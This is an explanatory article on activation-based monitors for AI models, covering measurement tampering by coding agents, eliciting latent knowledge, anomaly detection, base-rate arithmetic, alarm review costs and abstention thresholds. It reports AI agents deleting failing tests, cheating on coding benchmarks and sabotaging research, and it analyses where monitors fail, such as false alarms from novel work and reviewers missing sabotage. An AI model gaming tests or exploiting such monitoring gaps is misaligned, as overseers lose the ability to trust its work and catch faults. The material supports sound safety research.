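# False alarms, base rates and review costs for monitors of AI models' internal states

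## Monitors of a model's internal state, measurement tampering and harmless novelty

An internal-state monitor computes a suspicion score from the numbers inside an AI model as it works, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. Developers want such monitors for cases where a model's visible work looks fine but how the model arrived at it does not.

Coding agents are the plainest example. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, and revises it based on the results. Suppose a user asks one to fix a bug, and the fix counts if it passes a suite of automatic tests. One test fails. The agent can correct the faulty line so that the test passes, or delete the test so that only passing tests remain. The test report is all green either way, which is the problem with this pair of cases. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from them.

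Deleting the test is an instance of measurement tampering, making the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model that subverts several measurements at once, such as a code model that forces its unit tests to pass. Much of the work on coding agents uses a wider term, reward hacking, for any way of getting a good score without doing the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that makes cheating easy, and saw two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cheat outright.

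Anyone who compares the files before and after will notice a missing test, but other forms of tampering are harder to spot. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to configuration files, pinned software versions, timeouts and retries, and the selection of tests that run. Honest programmers change all of these too. A two-second timeout may be too short for a slow machine, and sometimes the test itself is wrong and should be edited. Whether an edit fixes a problem or hides one depends on what the program was supposed to do, so a reviewer who doesn't understand the program can't tell from the edit. A second set of tests that the agent never sees, like the one Gabor and colleagues use, would often settle the matter, but someone has to write it.

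### Where the idea comes from

The problem predates current coding agents. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a vault with a diamond in it, a camera, and an AI system that operates the vault's defences. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes a plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video looks just as good.

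A model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues argue that the model "knows" about the tampering in this sense. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

One obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions about easy cases, where people can check the answers, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. The ELK report explains why this might fail. The model could learn to translate what the predictor has computed, or it could learn to state whatever a person watching the video would believe. Both procedures give the right answers on the easy cases. They give different answers only when the person would be fooled, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

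ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) describes an approach that doesn't involve asking the model anything. Researchers collect cases in which they are sure that the diamond stayed put, and work out why the model predicts a diamond on camera in those cases. They then check whether the same explanation holds for each new case. Normally the picture is stable because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms, but if a robber has replaced the diamond with a replica, the picture is stable because the robber copied the original well. For the coding agent, the normal reason for a passing test is that the program computes the right answer.

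With mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC wanted to find inputs that a model *handles* strangely, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. A model may handle an odd input in the usual way or an ordinary one in an unusual way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because the picture shows an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard patch that someone trained the model to respond to. They treat a flag as a reason for further scrutiny, not as proof that something is wrong.

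ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation". Instead of an explanation, most of the general-purpose detectors that Keenan and colleagues review use statistics on the model's activations, which are simpler.

### Two ways to score activations

A language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model already computes these to produce its next token, so a monitor can score them without running the model a second time, and can do so before the code is finished.

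Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a model's activations add no information about a target Y for someone who has the model's complete input O. A frozen model computes its activations A from O by a fixed rule, so I(Y; A | O) = 0. A reader with the complete input and unlimited powers of analysis could therefore do at least as well as any probe. The case for using activations has to rest on convenience and savings in computation, because a very small classifier may find in them what a much larger one would need to extract from the text.

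An activation probe is such a classifier. To build a supervised probe, a developer gathers examples of the bad behaviour and of harmless behaviour, labels them, records the activations h, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for the bad examples and low for the others. The labels take work. For their dataset Jiang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, judge 136,900 coding sessions individually. They also fix what an alarm means. An agent that deletes one failing test while a second test still fails has cheated and gained nothing by it. Jiang and colleagues label that session as bad, on the ground that the attempt is what a developer should want to discourage, while a labelling scheme that counted only successful cheats would file it with the harmless ones.

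All this assumes that the developer has examples of the bad behaviour. Such examples may not exist for the tampering that worries ARC most, which is tampering by systems more capable than their overseers. An anomaly detector doesn't need them. Its developer fits it only to trusted data, cases in which somebody has established that nothing was wrong, and the detector scores each new case by its distance from those cases. The appeal of this method is the possibility, raised by Filan (2023) when introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, of detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

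Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a simple detector of this type. They described each case by a list of numbers x (the outputs of probes on all the model's layers), computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists over the trusted cases, and scored a new case by

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far the new case lies from the average trusted case, relative to how much the trusted cases vary in that direction.

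### Why harmless novelty sets off the anomaly detector

The distance d(x) grows when a case departs from the trusted data in any direction that the features record, whether or not the case involves tampering. The supervised probe's score changes only with movement along w. If a coding agent works in an unfamiliar programming language, or finds a cleverer algorithm than any in the trusted data, d(x) may rise as much as it does when the agent deletes a test. Such cases are examples of benign novelty, which is harmless input or behaviour unlike anything in the data the developer used to fit the monitor.

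A supervised probe can also raise a false alarm on a novel input if the input happens to push the activations along w, whereas an anomaly detector normally flags novel inputs because they are new. Supervised probes can also miss kinds of tampering that resemble none of the labelled examples.

Novelty is also likely to be common, because people can vouch for a case only if they understand it. Trusted cases therefore tend to be easier than the ones developers want the model for. In one of the datasets that Roger and colleagues built, the trusted programs are functions of at most four lines. All longer functions fall outside the trusted set, but a good tampering detector should not flag the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues concede in a footnote that setting an alarm level may be hard when a detector fitted to easy truthful answers must also accept difficult ones as normal.

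ARC worried from the start that the method might treat an inventive solution as just as suspicious as tampering. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and then one night a robber comes and the system stops him with an ingenious defence. The diamond is safe and the camera is accurate, but the diamond is on camera for a reason that was absent from the trusted cases.

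False alarms can also occur when a legitimate reason does appear in the trusted data, but only rarely. Developers can't be certain that their trusted data contain no tampering, so ARC's procedure allows for a small share ε of bad explanations among the trusted cases. The procedure then can't distinguish a legitimate reason that accounts for less than ε of those cases from a bad one. ARC considered this second kind of false alarm mild and manageable.

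ARC had two main replies to the problem of the inventive defence. The first is that in some uses it may be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar and have someone review it, as long as there isn't much of it. The second, more interesting reply uses several sensors, such as a camera above the diamond and a pressure plate under it. On a quiet night or after a foiled robbery, the diamond's presence explains both readings. A robber who takes the diamond has to deceive the camera and the plate separately, so its presence no longer explains why the readings agree. A detector that could trace both readings back to the first point where their causes meet might pass the inventive defence and still catch the theft. ARC thought this plausible but set it aside because it depended on the missing account of explanations.

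### Counting alarms

The terms for a monitor's errors come from a table of counts. In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs a monitor on 1,000 coding tasks and later learns the truth about each one.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all tasks that involve tampering, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The *detection rate*, which many papers call the true positive rate or recall, is the share of tampered tasks that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless tasks that raise an alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that come from tampered tasks, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The *flag rate* is the share of all tasks that raise an alarm, here 125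 out of 1,000, or 12.5%.

The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tasks that trigger an alarm, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 36% of alarms are false. That share rises steeply as tampering becomes rarer.

All the figures except the base rate also depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. If the developer lowers it, the monitor catches more tampering and flags more harmless work. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered task has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

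AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the tampered task and S⁻ that of the harmless one. Say two tampered tasks score 0.9 and 0.6, and four harmless tasks score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are eight pairs, the tampered task scores higher in seven of them, and the AUROC is 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. If each harmless task had a hundred copies, the AUROC would still be 0.875, although there would now be a hundred false alarms at any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 where there had been one. One can't work out from an AUROC how many alarms a reviewer will receive.

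Each of these rates also depends on the *monitored unit*, meaning whatever a single alarm decision covers. The table counts whole tasks, but a monitor could instead score each step of a task, and a 5% false-alarm rate per step can mean a higher rate per task. Gao gives the example of a harmless task with ten opportunities for an alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they aren't, the chance may be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and the per-step rate alone doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

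### What an alarm leads to

The mildest way an operator can respond to an alarm is to log it. Logging requires little besides storage, but it prevents nothing, and the log is useful only if somebody eventually reads it.

The operator can instead escalate the case, which means passing it to a judge that takes more resources to run. If the judge is a stronger model, each alarm uses computing time and adds delay. Many designs are cascades, in which a detector that needs little compute screens all the traffic and escalates only the suspicious or uncertain part. The detector may also abstain on a borderline case, giving no verdict and leaving it to the next judge.

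When the judge is a person, review is limited by the audit budget, which is the number or share of units that reviewers can check. Each false alarm then takes up a review that could have gone to a tampered task. False alarms may also gradually cause alarm fatigue, in which reviewers become less attentive and accurate because most of what they see is harmless.

Blocking tasks needs no reviewer, but doing so for every alarm in the table would stop 80 tampered tasks and 45 honest ones, burdening the users behind those 45. ARC considered a more drastic response, in which the operator shuts the system down and retrains it on the offending case, and noted that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes settings.

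## Why rare tampering makes most alarms false

In the invented example of 1,000 coding tasks, one task in ten involved tampering and 36% of the alarms were false. Suppose the developer runs the same monitor on work where only one task in a thousand involves tampering. The monitor still catches 80% of the tampering and flags 5% of the harmless tasks. In 100,000 tasks there are 100 cases of tampering, and 80 of them raise an alarm. The other 99,900 tasks are harmless and produce 4,995 alarms, so more than 98% of the 5,075 alarms are false.

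People usually greatly overestimate how likely such an alarm is to be true, because they think about the test's error rates and forget how rare the target is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. The disease affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 99 sick people and 9,999 healthy people would test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

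### Two break-ins in a million log entries

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to intrusion detection systems, programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces they leave, that each affects about ten entries. About twenty entries in a million therefore come from attempted break-ins, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

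Write p for the base rate, t for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A randomly chosen record is intrusive and raises an alarm with probability p·t. It is harmless and raises an alarm with probability (1 − p)·f. By Bayes' theorem, precision is the first of these as a share of their sum:

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Suppose the detector catches every break-in and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Each day, the site's security officer then gets two true alarms and about one false one, so precision is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001), or about 67%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets the same two true alarms and about 100 false ones, and precision drops to about 2%.

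Better detection hardly helps. The number of true alarms for each false one is

[p / (1 − p)] · (t / f).

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the ratio of true to false alarms by less than half. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this raises precision only from 58% to 66%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the ratio by a hundred. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate f must equal p·t / (1 − p), which for a rare event is roughly the base rate times the detection rate. The table gives the precision of a monitor with a 90% detection rate at other combinations of base rate and false-alarm rate.

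| Base rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |

The strictest false-alarm budget in Gao's tests of activation monitors was 5%, which is 5,000 times the rate in Axelsson's best case. The two rates apply to different units, and one request to a language model is much larger than ten log entries, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

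In this scenario, a record that raises no alarm is almost always harmless. With a 70% detection rate, about 6 in a million such records are intrusive. But a detector that was switched off would also raise no alarms, and it would be correct on 99.998% of records because so few are intrusive. For this reason, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects to measuring detectors by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In security work, the correct verdicts are overwhelmingly harmless events that raised no alarm.

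### How close real detectors came

In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared the published tests of the time with his requirement that a detector catch 70% of intrusions at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Signature detectors, which look for the patterns of known attacks, did fairly well, and the best one in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA came close. Anomaly detectors did worst. The two that Helman and Liepins had tested in 1993 had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Several systems missed the requirement by a factor of ten to a thousand, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been true.

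He acknowledged that the evidence against anomaly detectors was thin, because he could find only one report on them. The ranking also depends on what counts as an anomaly detector. Another system that came near his target, a hidden Markov model, learned patterns of normal activity from ordinary traffic and flagged departures from them, much as an anomaly detector does.

Signature detectors had good results, but in the DARPA evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the developers hadn't seen before, while their false-alarm rates stayed the same. This pattern matters for AI monitors. Axelsson suspected that it arose because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic, which would mean that nobody had tested the detectors on new harmless traffic. He couldn't check because US export restrictions kept him from getting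 the data.

Two decades later, Erbacher found little improvement. Most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, though a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. He calculated the effect on a network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (small chunks of data) an hour. If 0.37% of the packets raise false alarms and an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on duty at all times. He assumes that each flagged packet raises a separate alarm and that each alarm is reviewed separately. He acknowledges that the problem is milder for a detector that scores whole sessions, and he thinks researchers should study whether software could merge repeated alarms before anyone sees them.

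He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, others the share of alarms that are false, and others the share of attacks that the detector misses. The rates reported in two papers may well measure different things.

A detector with low precision can also have an excellent ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset that has 100 harmless cases for every attack. The detector can catch 99% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it then produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The researchers also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% and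 at least partly unsuitable performance measures in more than half. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% of those who replied agreed that the fallacy was frequent in the field.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who issue malicious commands through ordinary system tools. It produced far more false positives than the team had expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They still advise against tightening the detector much further, because they would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack.

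This is a reasonable preference if the analysts have time and keep paying attention. Axelsson had more doubts about their attention than their time. His security officer could easily investigate every alarm at one false alarm a day, but he still expected the officer to learn to ignore them because so few would be real. From studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships, he concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so this part of his argument is a guess about how people behave. The share of false alarms can be calculated, but whether it is tolerable depends on how reviewers react and what each review costs.

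### Harmless novelty as a separate group

The precision formula puts all harmless tasks together under a single false-alarm rate. For an anomaly detector, that average conceals a large difference, because the detector flags unfamiliar work much more readily than routine work. Let n be the share of tasks that are harmless but novel, and let f₁ and f₂ be the alarm rates on novel and familiar harmless tasks. Then

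precision = p·t / (p·t + n·f₁ + (1 − p − n)·f₂).

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a developer whose model does 100,000 tasks a day.

| | Tasks | Share that raise an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Benign novelty | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Familiar work | 97,990 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 0.5% | about 507 |

This monitor catches nine out of ten cases of tampering and flags only 0.5% of harmless tasks. But only 9 of its 507 alarms are for actual tampering, a precision of 1.8%.

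Most of the false alarms come from the 2% of tasks that are novel. If the developer removed every alarm on familiar work, reviewers would still receive 409 alarms a day and precision would rise only to 2.2%. Removing every alarm on novel work instead would raise precision to 8.4%. Precision of 50% would require no more than nine false alarms a day across both groups. Even with no alarms on familiar work, the false-alarm rate on novel tasks would have to fall from 20% to 0.45%, and any alarms on familiar work would lower that limit further.

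Raising the threshold reduces the alarms on novel tasks but also lets more tampering through. How much more depends on how well the monitor distinguishes the two. The monitor in the table flags 90% of tampering and 20% of novel tasks. If it responded only to unfamiliarity, it would flag the same share of both at any threshold, and its precision couldn't exceed 10 in 2,010, about 0.5%, even with no false alarms on familiar tasks.

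If the harmless cases in a benchmark are all familiar, the developer will measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and expect about 100 false alarms a day, when the actual number is 498. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. Three of its detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, and precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare the attacks were.

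### What a count of alarms can reveal

The arithmetic so far treats each alarm separately. This suits break-ins by unconnected outsiders, where the officer can learn little about one alarm from another. An operator can also consider alarms together. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* moves in this direction. It argues that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the system useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

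The reason to pool alarms is stronger for AI models because every copy of a model version has the same weights. If training has given one version a tendency to tamper, that tendency may appear wherever the version runs. Tampering may then be fairly common in one version and absent from most others.

In another invented example, fifty versions do 10,000 tasks each, and tampering again occurs in 1 task out of 10,000 overall. This time all 50 cases come from a single version, which tampers on 0.5% of its tasks. The monitor again catches 90% of tampering and flags 0.5% of harmless tasks.

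An honest version should produce about 50 alarms. If the alarms are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7, so a count of 60 would be unremarkable. The bad version produces 45 more alarms, all true, for a total of about 95. That is more than six standard deviations above the expected number, which is very unlikely to happen by chance even among fifty versions. Only 1.8% of the alarms from all fifty versions are true, compared with 47% of those from the bad version.

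With more tasks, the method can pick up rarer tampering. Over N tasks, tampering adds about N·p·t alarms, while the random variation in the false ones is about √(N·f). The extra alarms stand out by three standard deviations when

p ≈ (3 / t) · √(f / N).

This is a base rate of about 0.24% for 10,000 tasks and about 0.024% for a million. With a million tasks, the monitor would raise about 212 true alarms and 5,000 false ones. A reviewer checking the alarms one by one would find 96% of them false, but the total number of alarms would still be suspiciously high.

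The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, and they may not be. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an activation probe on agents that may leak information. At a threshold that flags 5% of benign control calls, 24% of the calls the probe flagged were real leaks, and the flags clustered within episodes. Alarms could also cluster across tasks if, for example, one customer submits many versions of the same unusual job. If false alarms arrive in bursts of five, 50 alarms amount to ten bursts, and the standard deviation of the count rises from 7 to about 16. The bad version's 45 extra alarms are then less than three standard deviations above normal.

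Counting alarms also assumes that models misbehave in clusters. It is of little use against a model that tampers only once, when it matters.

### When more novelty looks like more tampering

A more serious problem is that the expected count is accurate only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate accurately. Suppose the monitor flags 95 tasks out of 10,000. Tampering on 0.5% of the tasks would explain that, but so would an honest model whose false-alarm rate had doubled to 1%, which would give about 100 alarms. In the example with three groups, the overall false-alarm rate doubles when the number of novel tasks rises from 2,000 to about 4,500 a day. A new customer in an unfamiliar line of business might cause that increase.

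Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the usual correction. With a for the flag rate, the estimated base rate is

p = (a − f) / (t − f).

If 0.95% of tasks raise an alarm and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the formula puts the base rate of tampering at 0.5%. If the false-alarm rate has risen to 1%, the same share of alarms gives an estimate slightly below zero, which is compatible with no tampering. Edwards and colleagues stress that the detection and false-alarm rates have to carry over from the study that measured them to the population under investigation. Those rates can shift when the model's work changes.

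A similar problem arose in antibody surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic. In early April 2020, researchers in Santa Clara, California, tested 3,330 people for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. The test had earlier given two false positives among 401 people known not to have the antibodies, a rate of 0.5%. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, points out that a sample of that size is also compatible with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would by itself produce all 50 positives. His analysis of the Californian surveys put the share of people with antibodies between 0% and 2%, or between 0.7% and 1.5% if the false-positive rate was near 0.5%. In New York State, where infection was far more common than any plausible rate of error, the same method gave a much firmer estimate of between 13% and 17%.

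More data won't fix this. With a million tasks, the 212 extra alarms stood out because random variation was small compared with the total. But a rise in the share of novel tasks from 2% to 2.1%, or about 1,100 more of them, would add the same number of alarms.

Separating tasks by difficulty can help. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on detecting faults in industrial machines from their vibrations, applies the correction to each pool of cases separately, because its reviewers make more false-positive errors on hard cases. A model's developer could likewise compare the alarm rate on familiar work before and after an update. A rise in that rate would be harder to attribute to new kinds of task. The approach helps less with novel tasks, because their false-alarm rate is uncertain. For its hardest pool, the vibration study could only place the reviewers' false-positive rate between 15% and 30%,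 a range too wide to reliably estimate a base rate of 0.5%.

Reviewing some of the alarms is more direct. If the bad version produced the 95 alarms, 45 of them are true, and a random sample of 20 should contain about nine cases of tampering. If novelty produced them, the sample should contain none. This works well if reviewers can recognise tampering, but they may not be able to. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors examined records of AI research work. In their final reports, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones at a 50% credence threshold. Auditors with these error rates who reviewed all 95 alarms would flag about 42 if 45 were true and about 33 if none were, a difference of less than two standard deviations.

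The same study applies the precision formula to a case where only 1% of assignments involve sabotage. Out of 10,000 assignments, auditors would correctly flag about 55 and wrongly flag about 3,435, a precision of 1.6%. The study presents this as an illustration and assumes that the auditors' error rates stay the same. People who know that sabotage is rare may well become less ready to report it, whereas a probe with a fixed threshold gives the same score to the same activations whatever its operator believes.

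### The unknown base rate

A developer can calculate the false-alarm rate a monitor needs from a base rate and a target precision, but the theory doesn't provide the base rate. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and hoped that later work would replace them with measurements. His figure of two break-ins a day was a plausible guess for a small site in the 1990s, but there is no reason to expect a similar figure for tampering by AI models. The base rate greatly affects the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor catches 90% of tampering and flags 1% of harmless work, about nine in ten of its alarms are correct when one task in ten involves tampering, but fewer than one in a hundred are correct when one task in 10,000 does.

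Estimating a low base rate from the alarms themselves requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correcting for the test's errors, they estimated that 2.4% had HIV, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was large mainly because the study used to check the test included only 32 women without HIV.

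Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. None of the 49 honest assignments in the sabotage study received a credence of 90% or more, but the study does not treat the false-alarm rate at that level as zero. A true rate of 6% would produce no false alarms in 49 cases about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a monitor meets Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000 needs to run it on about 300,000 independent harmless cases without an alarm. Someone also has to establish that all of those cases were harmless.

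## Setting thresholds when reviews are costly and limited

A monitor can be worth running even if almost all of its alarms are false. An alarm with a 2% chance of being true may justify a fifteen-minute review if the possible harm is large. Whether it does depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, the cost of a review, and how often reviewers recognise tampering when they see it.

### Allow, review or block

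Take a single task that the monitor has scored. So far p has stood for the base rate. From here on, b is the base rate and p is the probability that this particular task involves tampering, given its score. The operator can allow the task, have someone review it, or block it. Let H be the harm done when tampering gets through, B the cost of blocking a harmless task, R the cost of a review, and q the chance that a reviewer recognises tampering. Assume for now that reviewers never mistake harmless work for tampering and that stopping a tampered task costs nothing. The expected costs are:

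| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p·H |
| Review | R + p·(1 − q)·H |
| Block | (1 − p)·B |

A review always costs R, and the harm still occurs if the task involves tampering and the reviewer misses it. Reviewing is therefore cheaper than allowing when the harm it prevents, p·q·H, is greater than R:

p > R / (q·H).

It is cheaper than blocking when

p < (B − R) / (B + (1 − q)·H).

Suppose that missed tampering does $20,000 of harm, blocking a harmless task costs $500, a review costs $50, and reviewers recognise nine in ten cases of tampering. The lower threshold for the probability of tampering is then 50 / 18,000, or about 0.28%, and the upper threshold is 450 / 2,500, or 18%. The operator should allow tasks below the lower threshold, block tasks above the upper one, and review those in between.

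The monitor that raised 507 alarms in 100,000 tasks had a precision of 1.8%, which is well inside the review range. With these costs, a day's work comes to:

| Policy | Reviews | Harm from missed tampering | Harmless work blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Block every alarm | $0 | $20,000 | $249,000 | $269,000 |
| Review every alarm | $25,350 | $38,000 | $0 | $63,350 |
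| Review every task | $5,000,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $5,020,000 |

Blocking every task that triggers an alarm costs more than having no monitor, because the operator stops 498 harmless tasks to catch nine bad ones. Reviewing the same alarms reduces the total cost by about two thirds.

This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If missed tampering did only $2,000 of harm, a review would be worth its cost only when the probability of tampering was above 2.8%, and the average alarm would be below that. Reviewing the average alarm also loses money if tampering is much rarer. At one case in 100,000 tasks, the monitor's precision drops to 0.18%, and a $50 review prevents about $32 of harm on average. Reviewing every alarm breaks even at a base rate of about 1.5 in 100,000.

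Suppose reviewers recognise only one case of tampering in ten. Reviewing is then cheaper than allowing only when p is above 2.5%. But blocking becomes cheaper than allowing at B / (H + B), or 2.44%, so review isn't the cheapest choice at any p. In general, there is a range where review is cheapest only if

R < q·H·B / (H + B).

In the example, the right-hand side is about $439 when q = 0.9. When q = 0.1, meaning reviewers miss nine cases in ten, it is just under $49, so a review isn't quite worth the $50 it costs.

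Real reviewers also sometimes judge harmless work to be harmful. If they do so with probability w, the cost of a review increases by (1 − p)·w·B. With the same costs as before and the error rates of the auditors in the sabotage study described earlier, review is the cheapest option only when p is between about 2.0% and 2.9%. The average alarm, with p at 1.8%, would no longer justify a review. The auditors' task was hard and differed from checking a single alarm, so their error rates may not apply here. Even so, the example shows how much the case for review depends on reviewers' accuracy.

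To apply the thresholds, the operator has to convert a score into a probability. Bayes' theorem gives

p / (1 − p) = [b / (1 − b)] · L,

where L is the likelihood ratio, the frequency of this score among tampered tasks divided by its frequency among harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a score must be about 28 times as common in tampering as in harmless work to justify a review, and about 2,200 times as common to justify blocking. If tampering became ten times as common, a ratio of 2.8 would be enough for a review. The right alarm threshold can therefore move a long way while the monitor itself stays the same.

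### Declining to decide

Sending the middle cases to someone else is a form of abstention. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied abstention in machines that read printed characters. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He also considered how to make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, which suits an operator with a fixed number of reviewers.

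Chow's rule is simplest when there are two classes and both kinds of error cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this form, in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. The classifier should answer "yes" when p is above 1 − c, "no" when p is below c, and abstain in between. At c = 0.2, it abstains between 20% and 80%. The cost model above reduces to this rule when H = B = 1, R = c and q = 1. The example's review range runs from 0.28% to 18% rather than centring on 50% because missed tampering costs forty times as much as blocking a harmless task.

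Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, worked out where to set two thresholds on a single scoring detector when costs are unequal. The detector abstains on scores between them. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the ROC curve whose slope depends on the costs and the ratio of harmless to harmful cases. The method allows an abstention to cost more for a harmful case than for a harmless one, so it can account for a reviewer who sometimes misses tampering. When every abstention costs the same, abstaining can help only if it costs no more than H·B / (H + B), about $488 in the example. Above that cost, the best classifier has a single threshold and never abstains.

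All of this assumes that p is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the operator only has to know which side of a threshold p lies on. If blocking starts at 80%, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. This helps less with rare tampering, where the lower threshold is 0.28%. The operator then has to tell 0.2% from 0.4%, and a base-rate estimate that is off by a factor of two can put a task on the wrong side of the threshold.

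For unfamiliar work, the estimate of p may have no good basis. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the classifier has seen similar cases but can't separate the classes well, perhaps because they overlap. The second is novelty, where the case is too unlike the training data to trust the classifier's answer. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity but not novelty. A probe could give an unfamiliar task a very low p, and the rule would allow the task even though the estimate means little.

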